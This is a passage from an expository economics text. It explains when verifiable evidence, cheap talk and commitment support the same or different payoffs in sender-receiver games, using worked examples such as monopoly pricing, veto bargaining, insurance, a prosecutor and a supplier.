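2. Every message m contains a worst-case type t*, much as in Seidmann and Winter's condition for full revelation. For every θ in m,

   u_S(a_R(t*), θ) ≤ u_S(a_R(θ), θ).

3. The prior and the receiver's response are continuous. The prior has a density, so no single type has positive probability. The receiver's best payoff varies continuously with his belief, and a small change in belief cannot make his optimal actions jump far from all those that were optimal before. If he is indifferent between actions, a slight change in belief can make all his optimal actions close to whichever one we choose among the sender's best and worst.

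The first assumption rules out the incentive to reveal one's type, which is what makes pools unravel. In monopoly pricing, a buyer who reveals her value gets 0, the lowest payoff any price can give her. The worst-case type is the highest value in the message, because the seller would charge that value and no buyer in the pool would gain at that price.

The first assumption can hold even if the buyer has some bargaining power. Suppose a coin toss decides who makes the final offer. If the buyer makes it, she offers 0 whatever she has disclosed, so her disclosure matters only when the seller makes it. Revealing her value still cannot help her. Her expected payoff would be 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 under cheap talk, and disclosure could bring it arbitrarily close to 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

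### Why any division into pools is an equilibrium

The proof starts with any division of the types into finitely many pools and any optimal response by the receiver to each pool. Each type sends the message that names exactly the types in its pool. After a message that no pool uses, the receiver holds the skeptical belief that the sender is the worst-case type.

A type cannot imitate another pool, because the message would be false. Types on a boundary may belong to two pools, but they have probability zero, so they can send whichever message they prefer without affecting the receiver's beliefs. If any type sends an unused message, the receiver responds with a_R(t*). The two inequalities above then give

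payoff in the pool ≥ u_S(a_R(θ), θ) ≥ u_S(a_R(t*), θ).

No type gains by deviating, so the division is an equilibrium.

This argument needs the evidence because, with words alone, buyers from the higher pool could imitate those in the lower one. It also needs the first assumption because a type that preferred full revelation could leave its pool by proving what type it is, and skeptical beliefs would not deter it.

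### Why pools can approximate any information structure

An information structure may randomly assign different signals to the same type. A sender randomises between two messages only if both give the same payoff, so the second step replaces this randomness with a fine division of the types.

To illustrate the problem, suppose values between 3/8 and 1/2 always produce signal A, while a fair coin decides between A and B for values above 1/2. Values below 3/8 form intervals by repeated halving, as before.

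After signal A, the seller's best price is 3/8. At that price he sells to 3/8 of all buyers, which contributes 9/64 to his profit, whereas a price of 1/2 would contribute 1/8. After signal B, his best price is 1/2. The buyer's expected payoff is 3/16, and the seller's is 5/16. The buyer gets more than the 1/6 available from intervals because half the high-value buyers pay 3/8 instead of 1/2.

The sender would not follow this rule herself. A buyer with a value of 0.82 would have to send A half the time and B half the time, but she would always send A because it leads to a lower price. If every high-value buyer did this, the seller would raise his price after A.

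This temptation disappears if the range from 1/2 to 1 is divided into ten strips of width 0.05, with the odd-numbered strips in pool B and the even-numbered strips in pool A. A buyer with a value of 0.82 is now in B and cannot prove that she belongs to A. Each pool contains the same share of high-value buyers as before, so the seller's best prices are still 3/8 and 1/2. The expected payoffs are therefore exactly (3/16, 5/16), without any randomisation.

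The two arrangements treat individual buyers differently. With the coin, buyers with values of 0.78 and 0.82 both pay 7/16 on average. With the strips, the first always pays 3/8 and the second always pays 1/2. The theorem requires only the ex ante payoffs to match.

Here the match is exact, but in general there is a small error. Ali and colleagues make three successive approximations, each of which changes either player's expected payoff by at most ε/3:

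- They first alter each belief slightly so that the receiver's response no longer depends on a tie. At the corner (1/4, 1/4), the seller is indifferent between a low price and 1/2 in every group. Removing a few of the highest-value buyers makes him strictly prefer the low price. The buyers removed form an additional group with a very small probability.
- They then merge groups that produce similar beliefs, which leaves finitely many groups.
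- Finally, they divide the type space into small cells and assign each cell to one group. Each group receives roughly the right share of the types in every region, as in the example with strips.

The result is a finite division into pools with payoffs within ε of the original ones. This division is an equilibrium by the first step of the proof. The proof does not require a description of the achievable set, so it also works in games where nobody has calculated that set.

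### The comparison with cheap talk

Every payoff profile that cheap talk supports is achievable, so by the theorem disclosure equilibria can approximate it as closely as desired. If the cheap-talk equilibrium divides the types into finitely many pools, disclosure supports its payoffs exactly.

In monopoly pricing, cheap talk does not support everything that evidence supports, since it supports only one point of the triangle. No form of evidence can support profiles outside the achievable set, so rich evidence already supports almost every profile that any evidence could. Adding cheap talk to rich evidence changes virtually nothing under these assumptions.

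The theorem also means that the sender can get arbitrarily close to her commitment payoff without committing. In their 2019 survey *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris warned against taking the corner (1/4, 1/4) too literally. To reach it, someone would have to know every buyer's value and commit to a rule for informing the seller, and buyers would not want to report their values truthfully to that person. Under disclosure, the buyer can send evidence directly to the seller and cannot misreport.

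However, the buyer needs suitable evidence. To join pool A in the example, she would have to prove that her value lies between 3/8 and 1/2 or in one of five separate strips, without revealing which. An ordinary payslip or purchase history would not prove this. Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary might have to create such evidence. The intermediary would still need reliable information about buyers, but would not need to decide what each buyer disclosed.

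Disclosure can also support worse payoffs for the sender, here the buyer, than cheap talk does. Her expected payoff is at least 1/8 under cheap talk, but 0 in the fully revealing equilibrium that disclosure also allows. The seller gets at least 1/4 in either case. Evidence also raises the buyer's best possible payoff, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. One refinement, which slightly favours telling the whole truth, selects outcomes in which every buyer gets the good, but it does not determine how the players divide the gains.

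### Bargaining over a policy

The sender may be worst off under full revelation even when no money changes hands. In veto bargaining, which is roughly how legislatures and presidents bargain, a proposer suggests a policy and a chooser either accepts it or keeps the status quo. The chooser knows her own ideal policy, θ, and sends a message before the proposal.

In *Veto Threats*, Matthews (1989) studied this game with cheap talk and found only two kinds of equilibria. In the more informative kind, the chooser says which of two sets contains her type. One message leads to a compromise proposal, which she sometimes vetoes, and the other leads to the proposer's favourite policy, which she never vetoes.

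For example, suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal policy is 1, and the chooser's ideal θ is uniform on [0, 1]. Each player loses the square of the distance between the policy and his or her ideal. In one equilibrium, choosers with ideals above about 0.79 say "high" and the others say "low". The proposer suggests 1 after "high" and about 0.59 after "low". A chooser at the cutoff is indifferent because her ideal is halfway between the two proposals. Choosers with ideals below about 0.29 veto the proposal of 0.59 because their ideals are closer to the status quo.

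Words can convey something here because choosers with high ideals also want a high policy. In monopoly pricing, all buyers want a low price.

Ali and colleagues consider a version in which the proposer always wants a higher policy. The chooser accepts any proposal up to 2θ, which is as far above her ideal as the status quo is below it. If the proposer knows θ, he proposes 2θ and leaves her no better off than the status quo. The first assumption therefore holds, and disclosure can approximate every achievable profile, even though nobody has yet characterised the achievable set.

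Cheap talk has even less effect in this version than in Matthews's. Suppose two messages led to different positive proposals, a₁ < a₂, each of which some choosers accepted. Anyone who chose a₂ would have an ideal policy of at least (a₁ + a₂)/2 and would therefore also accept a₁ + a₂. The proposer would rather propose a₁ + a₂ than a₂, so a₁ and a₂ cannot both occur in equilibrium.

Disclosure can support many different proposals. Let θ again be uniform on [0, 1], and let the proposer's payoff equal the policy. The chooser's payoff is the reduction in her squared loss relative to the status quo, so accepting policy a gives her a(2θ − a). With no information, the proposer suggests 1, and the expected payoffs are 1/4 for the chooser and 1/2 for the proposer. If the chooser can prove whether θ is above or below 1/2, the proposer suggests 1 or 1/2 respectively, and the payoffs rise to 9/32 and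 5/8. Halving the lower interval again and again, without end, gives payoffs of 2/7 and 2/3.

The theorem does not apply to the earlier example in which the proposer's favourite policy is 1. There, a chooser whose ideal is also 1 would gain by proving it, because the proposer would then suggest that policy. Under the theorem's assumptions, full revelation is unattractive to every chooser because the proposer always prefers a higher policy.

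### Insurance and the risk of disclosure

An insurance customer knows her risk of a loss. A monopoly insurer sees her evidence and then offers her a menu of contracts. If the insurer knows her exact risk, he can charge so much for full cover that she is indifferent between buying it and staying uninsured.

Suppose a customer has wealth of 100, a one-half chance of losing 75, and utility equal to the square root of her wealth. Without insurance, her expected utility is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. She would pay up to 43.75 for full cover, since the square root of the remaining 56.25 is 7.5. Her expected loss is 37.5, so an insurer who knows her risk charges 43.75, makes an expected profit of 6.25, and leaves her with none of the gain from insurance.

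A higher-risk customer may do better if the insurer cannot distinguish her from lower-risk customers. They will not pay as much for cover, and if the insurer offers them a cheaper contract, she can buy it too. To persuade her to buy more cover instead, he has to leave her some of the gain.

The worst-case type is the highest-risk customer. If the insurer assumes an unexpected message comes from that customer, he sets a premium that lower-risk customers reject, so nobody gains by sending the message. Ali and colleagues show that the remaining assumptions hold when the insurer's menu is described appropriately. Disclosure can therefore approximate both the best achievable outcome for customers and the fully revealing outcome, in which they gain nothing from insurance.

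This matters for laws on genetic testing such as the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which prohibits health insurers from basing contracts on test results. Permitting disclosure could help customers if they can make partial statements, such as "my result is one of these", and the insurer responds with better terms. But it could also lead to an equilibrium in which customers have to reveal everything, and they might then prefer a ban. The theorem alone supports neither permitting disclosure nor banning it, because the effect depends on which equilibrium follows. The model also assumes that evidence costs nothing and that customers already know their risk.

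In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Ali and colleagues also include bilateral trade with interdependent values, where one player's private information affects what the good is worth to both. For instance, a product's quality, known only to the supplier, may determine both the supplier's costs and the product's value to the buyer.

### When a few types are too large

The approximation by strips requires types that can be divided among pools. It can fail when one type has a large probability.

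Suppose the buyer's value is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. An uninformed seller charges 2 and earns 4/3, since a price of 1 would earn 1. The buyer gets 0. The best information structure for the buyer puts all the low-value buyers in a group with half the high-value buyers. The seller is indifferent between charging 1 and 2 in that group, and charges 1. The other high-value buyers pay 2. The buyer's expected payoff is now 1/3, and the seller's is still 4/3.

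Disclosure cannot approximate this outcome. If the vague message {1, 2} ever led to a price of 1, every high-value buyer would strictly prefer it to proving {2}. High-value buyers would then make up at least two-thirds of those sending it, so the seller would charge 2 instead. The buyer's payoff is therefore 0 in every equilibrium, as Ali and colleagues show for the general two-type case in which the uninformed seller charges the high value.

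The comparison with information structures fails in this example, but disclosure still supports more payoff profiles than cheap talk. Cheap talk supports only (0, 4/3). With evidence, low-value buyers can also prove their type and pay 1, which raises the seller's payoff to as much as 5/3 without changing the buyer's.

Small differences between buyers would restore the missing outcome. If 1,000 equally likely values between 2 and 2.001 replace the value 2, then 499 of them can share a pool with the value 1, and the other 501 can form a second pool. The seller now strictly prefers to charge 1 in the first pool, and buyers in the second pool cannot prove that they belong to the first. The buyer's expected payoff is about 1/3.

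A second theorem in the paper generalises this idea. For any permitted error ε, there is a probability γ such that if no type has probability above γ, disclosure can approximate every achievable profile to within ε. The three assumptions must still hold, except that the prior need not have a density. The evidence must also be precise enough to distinguish almost identical types.

### What happens when an assumption fails

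If some types gain by revealing themselves, unravelling can occur again, as it did for the earlier sender with payoff √a. Ali and colleagues use such a sender to show that the theorem fails without its first assumption. She gets her best achievable payoff only by giving no information, which disclosure rules out.

The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose θ is uniform on [0, 1] and the receiver chooses between two actions. The receiver gets 1 − θ from action 1 and θ from action 2. Action 1 gives the sender 1 if θ is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always gives the sender 1/2.

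If the receiver knows θ, it takes action 1 for low types, who get 0, and action 2 for high types, who get 1/2. Each group would rather be mistaken for the other, so the fully vague message has no worst-case type. Full revelation gives payoffs of (1/4, 3/4), but no disclosure equilibrium has payoffs close to these. After the vague message, the receiver must take one of the actions with probability at least one-half. High types gain by being vague if that is action 1, and low types gain if it is action 2.

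Cheap talk cannot support full revelation here either. It supports only the payoff profile (1/2, 1/2), which disclosure also supports because all types can send the vague message and the receiver can always choose action 2. Without the second assumption, disclosure cannot support every achievable payoff profile, but in this example cheap talk gains no advantage over it.

The third assumption matters when a desired action is optimal only because of an exact tie. For example, suppose the sender has one of two types, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The receiver can guess the type and get 2 if correct and 0 if wrong, or take a safe action and get 1. The sender gets 1 from the safe action and 0 from either guess. The safe action is optimal only when the receiver believes both types are equally likely, because otherwise guessing the likelier type has an expected payoff above 1.

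An information structure can create this exact belief with probability 0.6 by grouping all of the less likely type with an equal probability of the other, so the sender can achieve 0.6. But with disclosure, if a vague message led to the safe action, both types would always send it. The receiver's belief would then remain at 0.7 and 0.3, and he would guess. The sender therefore gets 0 in every equilibrium, as she does under cheap talk. Ali and colleagues give this example for any number of types and note that it extends to a continuum, so dividing the types more finely does not solve the problem, and a small change in belief always destroys the tie.

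The theorem also relies on evidence that can express every true statement about the sender's type. *The Limits of Verifiability* examines a sender who knows more than her evidence can prove and whose interests partly agree with the receiver's. Tying her claims to her evidence makes them more credible but prevents her from communicating what she can't prove. Verifiability helps communication when the sender's and receiver's interests differ enough, and hinders it when they are close.

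## Why neither technology dominates when the sender's aims do not depend on the facts

A prosecutor may want a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a salesperson may earn the same commission on a bad product as on a good one. Such senders have state-independent preferences, also called transparent motives, meaning that their payoff depends on the receiver's action and not on the type. Titova and Zhang observe that either technology can be better for such a sender in every equilibrium. Two small examples prove this, and both can be explained with a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief.

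### The sender's payoff at each belief

Suppose there are two types, and let p be the probability that the receiver assigns to one of them. The receiver's best action depends only on p, and the sender's payoff depends only on that action, so we can write the payoff as a function v(p). If the receiver is indifferent between several actions at p, v(p) is the payoff from the one the sender likes best. For the prosecutor, p is the probability of guilt, and v(p) is 0 when p is below one half and 1 otherwise.

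A sender who can commit may create any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, so the commitment payoff is the highest average of v over such beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this equals the value at the prior of v's concave closure, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below v. To find it on a graph, we draw straight lines between points on v and take the greatest height any of them reaches at the prior. In the prosecutor's case, the line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) gives a payoff of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3.

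### Why cheap talk allows only flat lines

As in the judge's game, every message used under cheap talk must give the sender the same payoff. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a payoff is possible in a cheap-talk equilibrium exactly when the receiver's beliefs can average to the prior and, at each of those beliefs, the receiver has a best response, possibly a random one, that gives the sender this payoff.

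These conditions limit how much the sender can get. Since the beliefs average to the prior p, at least one of them is no higher than p and at least one is no lower. The common payoff cannot exceed the highest value of v on either side, so the best cheap-talk payoff is at most

min{ max v(q) over q ≤ p, max v(q) over q ≥ p }.

Lipnowski and Ravid show that the sender can always reach this bound. As a function of p, the bound is the quasiconcave envelope of v. A function is quasiconcave if its value between any two beliefs is never below the lower of its values at those two. The envelope is the lowest quasiconcave function that is nowhere below v. On the graph, commitment lets the sender connect points on v with lines of any slope, while cheap talk allows only horizontal lines. The result also holds for more than two types.

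In one example, a think tank advises a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, with equal probability. The think tank gets 1 from reform 1, 2 from reform 2 and 0 from the status quo, whichever reform is good. The lawmaker is willing to pass a reform only if it is good with probability at least 3/4. Let p be the probability the lawmaker assigns to reform 2 being good. Then the think tank's payoff, v(p), is 1 for p up to 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upwards.

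At the prior of 1/2, the highest value to the left is 1 and the highest to the right is 2, so the best cheap-talk payoff is 1. Honest recommendations would not be an equilibrium, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2. It can solve this problem by making that recommendation less informative:

- If reform 2 is good, the think tank always recommends it. If reform 1 is good, it still recommends reform 2 one time in three.
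- After a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker believes it is good with probability exactly 3/4, and passes it half the time.
- The think tank expects 2 × 1/2 = 1 from recommending reform 2. It also gets 1 from recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes.

The general proof works in the same way. It starts with any information structure under which every message is worth at least s to the sender, where s is no lower than the babbling payoff. If a message is worth more than s, the sender can mix in other types, which moves the receiver's belief back towards the prior, until the message is worth exactly s. This method cannot make a bad message better, so the worst message limits what the sender can get.

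Cheap talk helps the think tank because some beliefs on each side of the prior are better for it than the prior itself. If v never falls as p rises, as with the prosecutor, no belief below the prior is better for the sender than the prior, so cheap talk gives the sender no more than silence would.

Lipnowski and Ravid also show that with finitely many types and actions, for almost every prior, commitment gives the sender strictly more than cheap talk unless cheap talk already gives the highest payoff that any belief could produce. The think tank could get 5/3 with commitment, since the line from (0, 1) to (3/4, 2) has that height at 1/2.

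### What evidence guarantees, and what it rules out

With rich evidence, different messages can give the sender different payoffs, because a type may be unable to send the better one. But each type must still get at least what it could get by proving which type it is. For instance, if reform 2 is good, the think tank can prove it and get a payoff of 2.

Full revelation is always an equilibrium when the sender's aims do not depend on the facts, because all types rank the actions in the same way and every vague message therefore has a worst-case type. If the receiver also breaks ties against the sender, full revelation gives each type only its guaranteed minimum, making it the sender's worst disclosure equilibrium. It is also the best possible outcome for the receiver, so the receiver's best payoff is never lower under disclosure than under cheap talk.

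For two types, we can often calculate the sender's payoff exactly. Let p be the probability that the receiver assigns to the good type. Suppose v never falls as p rises, and the sender gets less than v(1) at the prior.

Under disclosure, the good type must then always prove itself, as in the judge's game, because any vague message it used would attract every bad type and pay less than v(1). This leaves the bad type with v(0). If the receiver has a unique best action at the prior p, the sender's expected payoffs are

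cheap talk: v(p)

disclosure: p × v(1) + (1 − p) × v(0).

The second expression is the height at p of the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. The sender does better with disclosure if v is below this line at the prior, and with cheap talk if v is above it.

### Two games with opposite rankings

For the prosecutor, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a height of 0.3 at the prior, and v is 0 there. The prosecutor therefore gets 0.3 from disclosure and 0 from cheap talk, as we found by checking each equilibrium directly.

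The ranking is reversed in the following game, constructed for this comparison. A supplier knows whether its machines are reliable, which the customer considers equally likely to be true or false. The customer orders no machines, two or three, and the supplier earns 1 on each. We measure the customer's payoff relative to ordering two:

| Customer's order | Payoff if reliable | Payoff if unreliable |
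|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | −2 |

Let p be the probability that the machines are reliable. Ordering none gives the customer 1 − 3p on average, which is positive only if p is below 1/3. Ordering three gives 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. The supplier's value function is therefore 0 below 1/3, 2 from 1/3 up to 2/3, and 3 at 2/3 or above.

Under cheap talk, the customer orders two machines at the prior of 1/2, which gives the supplier 2. No equilibrium gives the supplier a different payoff. At least one message must leave the customer's belief at or below 1/2, where the supplier gets at most 2, and at least one must leave it at or above 1/2, where the supplier gets at least 2. All messages sent in equilibrium give the supplier the same payoff, so that payoff must be 2. The customer always orders two machines and gets 0.

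Under disclosure, when the supplier's machines are reliable, it proves this and sells three. If it offers no proof, the customer concludes that they are unreliable and orders none. The supplier gets 3/2 on average, and the customer gets 1. By the argument above, these are the only possible payoffs.

With commitment, the supplier could create the beliefs 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability. The customer would order two machines at 1/3 and three at 2/3, for an average of 2.5. No information structure does better, because the concave closure is a straight line from (1/3, 2) to (2/3, 3) and equals 2.5 at the midpoint. The customer is indifferent between two orders at each belief and gets 0.

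| | Prosecutor | Judge | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Rich disclosure | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Commitment | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each technology supports only one payoff profile in each game. The prosecutor therefore does better in every disclosure equilibrium than in every cheap-talk equilibrium, and the supplier does worse. The judge and the customer both prefer disclosure.

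The difference comes from what an uninformed receiver would do. The judge would acquit, so the prosecutor has nothing to lose by revealing the type. The customer would order two machines, and disclosure exchanges this safe order for an even chance of three or none. Changing the prior can therefore reverse the ranking even if the players' preferences stay the same:

| Probability that the machines are reliable | Supplier, cheap talk | Supplier, disclosure | Supplier, commitment |
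|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 2.25 or 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the customer orders three machines without any evidence, so disclosure has a pooling equilibrium as well as the revealing one.

Disclosure can also be better when cheap talk is informative. The think tank gets 1 from its best cheap-talk equilibrium but 3/2 under disclosure. If reform 2 is good, the think tank can prove this and get 2. If reform 1 is good, it gets at most 1, because the lawmaker would not pass reform 2 after a vague message that the think tank always sent when reform 1 was good.

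The same ranking holds in Lipnowski and Ravid's broker example, which has a continuum of types. An investor holds a position of 1/2 in an asset, and only the broker knows the ideal position, which is uniform on [0, 1]. The investor pays the broker a fee of φ per unit traded and also loses half the squared distance between the final position and the ideal one. The investor therefore stops trading φ short of the position that would be best without the fee.

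The broker can credibly say whether the ideal position is above or below 1/2, since both messages lead to the same size of trade, 1/4 − φ, if φ is below 1/4. No cheap-talk equilibrium gives the broker more. With a fee of 1/8, the broker earns 1/64, or about 0.0156. Under full revelation, the average trade is (1/2 − φ)², so the broker earns 9/512, or about 0.0176, at the same fee. Since full revelation is the broker's worst disclosure equilibrium, the broker is better off under disclosure whichever equilibrium the players reach.

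### Which outcomes disclosure supports

With more than two types, disclosure often has many equilibria. Titova and Zhang describe them by their outcomes, where an outcome specifies the probability of each action for each type. They assume that the receiver has finitely many actions and that no two are worth the same to the sender. Three properties matter:

- An outcome is incentive-compatible if each type gets at least what it would get by proving itself.
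- It is obedient if each action is optimal for a receiver who knows only that the outcome calls for that action.
- It is deterministic if each type leads to one action with certainty.

Every equilibrium outcome is incentive-compatible and obedient. Conversely, every deterministic outcome with these two properties is an equilibrium outcome. The proof is the same as for pools of buyers, with one pool for each action.

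The prosecutor's commitment outcome is incentive-compatible and obedient but not deterministic, because the judge convicts an innocent defendant with probability 3/7. If one type leads to several actions in equilibrium, the receiver must be randomising after some message. The receiver is then indifferent, and would give the sender a higher expected payoff by always choosing the action the sender prefers. Such an equilibrium therefore cannot give the sender the full commitment payoff. This leads to Titova and Zhang's second theorem, that disclosure supports the commitment payoff if and only if some commitment outcome is both deterministic and incentive-compatible.

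The supplier's commitment outcome fails both tests. If the machines are reliable, the customer orders three with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, so the supplier sells 8/3 on average, but it could sell three by proving that the machines are reliable.

### More types, or labels for the same types

The requirement that outcomes be deterministic matters less when each type has only a small probability. An earlier version of Titova and Zhang's paper, which Titova wrote alone in 2022, replaces the two types of defendant with degrees of guilt distributed uniformly on [0, 1]. The judge wants to convict defendants whose guilt is at least 0.7, so 30 percent deserve conviction, as before. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad.

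Now suppose the prosecutor sends the message [0.4, 1] if guilt is at least 0.4, and [0, 0.4] otherwise. Half the defendants in the upper group deserve conviction, so the judge is willing to convict them all. A prosecutor cannot truthfully send the upper message when the defendant's guilt is below 0.4. The conviction rate is 60 percent, which equals the commitment payoff. The judge treats defendants differently than in the original commitment outcome, always convicting those between 0.4 and 0.7 and never convicting those below 0.4.

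Titova and Zhang generalise this result. If the types form a continuum and none has positive probability, a deterministic commitment outcome always exists. If the receiver also has only two actions, at least one such outcome is incentive-compatible, so disclosure supports the commitment payoff. This is because the sender wants to include every type for which the receiver would willingly take the sender's preferred action, as including these types makes that action easier to justify. With finitely many types and two actions, the sender's loss relative to commitment is no more than the probability of a single borderline type, so the loss shrinks to zero as types become more numerous and each becomes less likely.

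The extra types need not affect anyone's payoff. In another version of the model, each type comes with a random label, and the sender can prove statements about the label. Suppose case files have numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone knows that innocent defendants have numbers below 0.7. The prosecutor can then prove that a file number is at least 0.4 without proving whether it is below 0.7, and the judge again convicts 60 percent. Titova and Zhang prove that, with suitable labels and finitely many types, every incentive-compatible and obedient outcome, deterministic or not, is an equilibrium outcome.

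Labels would help the supplier too, raising its best disclosure payoff from 1.5 to 2.25. That is more than the 2 it gets from cheap talk but less than the commitment payoff of 2.5. Incentive compatibility requires that a supplier with reliable machines always sell three. The supplier then does best by pooling half the unreliable cases with the reliable ones, which leaves the probability of reliability at exactly 2/3. The customer orders three machines in 75 percent of cases and none in the rest, so the supplier sells 2.25 on average. The ranking of the two technologies can therefore depend on how finely the evidence divides cases that are equivalent to both players.

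### When cheap talk matches commitment

Kamenica and Lin prove a similar theorem for cheap talk. If there are finitely many types and actions, and preferences have no accidental ties, a cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff if and only if some best information structure involves no randomisation. Their main theorem allows the sender's preferences to depend on the type.

Suppose an information structure is best for the sender and assigns one message to each type. Without accidental ties, the receiver strictly prefers one action after each message, and would still choose it if the belief changed slightly. If some type preferred the action that follows another message, a committed sender could let that type send the other message with a small probability. The receiver's actions would stay the same and the sender's payoff would rise, so the original structure could not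 have been the best. Each type must therefore prefer its own message, and the sender can use the same messages without commitment.

Under cheap talk, a sender with state-independent preferences must get the same payoff from every message the sender uses. If no two actions are worth the same to the sender, these messages must all lead to the same action. Kamenica and Lin show that, apart from accidental ties, cheap talk then gives the commitment payoff only if babbling does. Disclosure does not have this restriction, because different groups of types can lead to different actions.

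In the prosecutor example with two types, the only commitment outcome is random, so neither disclosure nor cheap talk gives the commitment payoff. With a continuum of degrees of guilt, disclosure gives the prosecutor 0.6 without randomisation, but cheap talk still gives 0. Kamenica and Lin note that their equivalence depends on having finitely many types. When no single type has positive probability and there are finitely many actions, the sender never needs to randomise under commitment, but may still do better with commitment than with cheap talk.

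The theorem applies to schools that grade students. A grading scheme is unfair if students who are identical in every respect that matters to the school or to employers can get different grades. Apart from accidental ties, a school gains by committing to a grading policy if and only if its ideal scheme is unfair. Irrelevant differences between students work like the labels on case files, but the school can use them only if it commits to a policy, because otherwise it would give everyone the more profitable grade.

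Cheap talk matches commitment more often when the sender's preferences can depend on the type. Kamenica and Lin calculate that if every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and there are many types, commitment has no value in about a quarter of games with two actions and 1/27 of games with three. In the games where commitment has no value, evidence cannot raise the sender's best payoff, because cheap talk already achieves the commitment payoff, which is the upper bound.

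### A seller with a cheap product and a bundle

Even with a continuum of types, disclosure is not always better for the sender than cheap talk. This was true of the sender with payoff √a, where the receiver had a continuum of actions, and it can also be true when the receiver has only three actions.

In the main example of *Withholding Verifiable Information*, a seller knows a product's quality, which is uniform on [0, 1]. The buyer does best to buy nothing if expected quality is below 1/2, the product alone if it is at least 1/2 but below 3/4, and a bundle of the product and an add-on if it is at least 3/4. The seller earns a profit of 1 on the bundle and r on the product alone, where r is between 0 and 1.

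If r is 0.5, the best information structure divides qualities into three groups. The buyer buys the product alone when quality is between 5/16 and 11/16, the bundle when it is between 1/4 and 5/16 or above 11/16, and nothing when it is below 1/4. The bundle group combines very good products with some mediocre ones, so its average quality is 3/4. No seller in the product-alone group could sell the bundle by proving quality, so this is also a disclosure equilibrium. The seller's expected profit is 0.5625.

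If r is 0.6, the seller sells the product alone at qualities up to 53/64 under the best information structure. This outcome is not incentive-compatible, because sellers with qualities between 3/4 and 53/64 would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle. In the best disclosure equilibrium, the seller sells the product alone at qualities in [1/4, 3/4] and the bundle at qualities above 3/4 or between about 0.19 and 0.25. The seller's profit is about 0.609, compared with 0.6125 under commitment.

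Raising r further, above about 0.618, makes cheap talk more profitable than disclosure. Expected quality under the prior is exactly 1/2, so an uninformed buyer will buy the product alone, and the best cheap-talk profit is r. Under disclosure, sellers above 3/4 always sell the bundle, so they cannot raise the average quality of the group that sells the product alone. That group therefore cannot be larger than [1/4, 3/4], and the best disclosure profit remains r/2 + 0.309.

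| Profit on the product alone | Best cheap-talk profit | Best disclosure profit | Commitment profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.609 | 0.6125 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.709 | 0.8 |

When r is 0.8, even a seller with commitment power would reveal nothing, and cheap talk lets the seller do the same. Evidence prevents this silence because sellers with the best products prove their quality. The table compares only the best equilibria, but cheap talk can also leave the seller with no profit, because an uninformed buyer is indifferent between buying the product and buying nothing.

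*Withholding Verifiable Information* gives a general condition that rules out this problem. With three or more actions, disclosure supports the commitment payoff if the sender's payoff rises steeply enough from one action to the next, relative to the increase in expected quality each step requires. A low r has this effect because most of the profit then comes from the last step.

### How one more provable message can hurt

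In all these games, the sender knows the type from the start. Escudé instead studies a sender who at first knows no more than the receiver but can investigate in secret, at no cost. The truth is either high or low, and after investigating, the sender assigns probability s to "high". The messages available to the sender depend on s, so evidence can prove what the sender has learned but not how thorough the investigation was.

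In Escudé's example, the sender gets 0 if the receiver thinks "high" has probability below 2/5, 2 if it is between 2/5 and 4/5, and 3 if it is at least 4/5. If the prior is 1/2 and the sender can only talk, the equilibrium payoff is 2, which the sender can get by learning nothing.

Adding one message that the sender can use only if s is at least 9/10 lowers the payoff to 5/3, even though all the old messages are still available. If the receiver still treated the old messages as a sign of ignorance, the sender would still get 2 from sending them. But the sender could then secretly run a test that leads to s = 9/10 with probability 5/9 and to s = 0 otherwise. The sender would prove good news and get 3, or claim to know nothing after bad news and get 2. The average would be 23/9, or about 2.56, which is more than 2, so the sender would always investigate.

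The receiver anticipates this and treats a claim of ignorance as bad news. In equilibrium, the sender runs this test, gets 3 with probability 5/9 and 0 otherwise, and so expects 5/3. The sender would prefer not to investigate but can't prove that it hasn't. If the receiver could observe whether the sender investigated, the sender could choose not to and keep the payoff of 2.

The sender chooses this test because they would also be tempted to switch secretly to a less demanding one. Suppose the receiver took a proof of "at least 9/10" to mean that the sender was certain. The sender could then secretly choose a test that produced enough evidence for the proof more often. The receiver must therefore assume that the sender has only just enough evidence for each claim. Bad news must also be as bad as possible, because this makes good news more likely.

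What the sender can prove therefore affects the payoff in both directions:

| What the sender can prove | Sender's equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| That "high" has a probability of at least 9/10 | 5/3 |
| Only that "high" is certain | 3/2 |
| Exactly what the investigation found | 9/4 |

The sender does worst and the receiver does best when the sender can prove only what it knows for certain, because the sender then learns the whole truth and reveals it. When the sender can prove any finding, it runs a test that leads to s = 2/5 or s = 4/5, reports the result, and gets the commitment payoff.

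Escudé proves that adding a message can hurt the sender only if no claim the sender could already prove yields a higher payoff than the prior belief. Once the sender can prove "at least 9/10", further messages never lower the payoff. Adding a proof of "at least 4/5" raises it from 5/3 to 15/8, and then adding one of "at least 2/5" raises it to 9/4, more than the sender could get from cheap talk alone.

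## What cheap talk adds to a disclosure game

A job applicant who shows a degree can also say which job they want, and a firm that publishes its accounts can comment on them. In models of such situations, the sender has evidence and can also say anything about it. Adding this cheap talk cannot make the sender worse off in every equilibrium, although adding evidence can.

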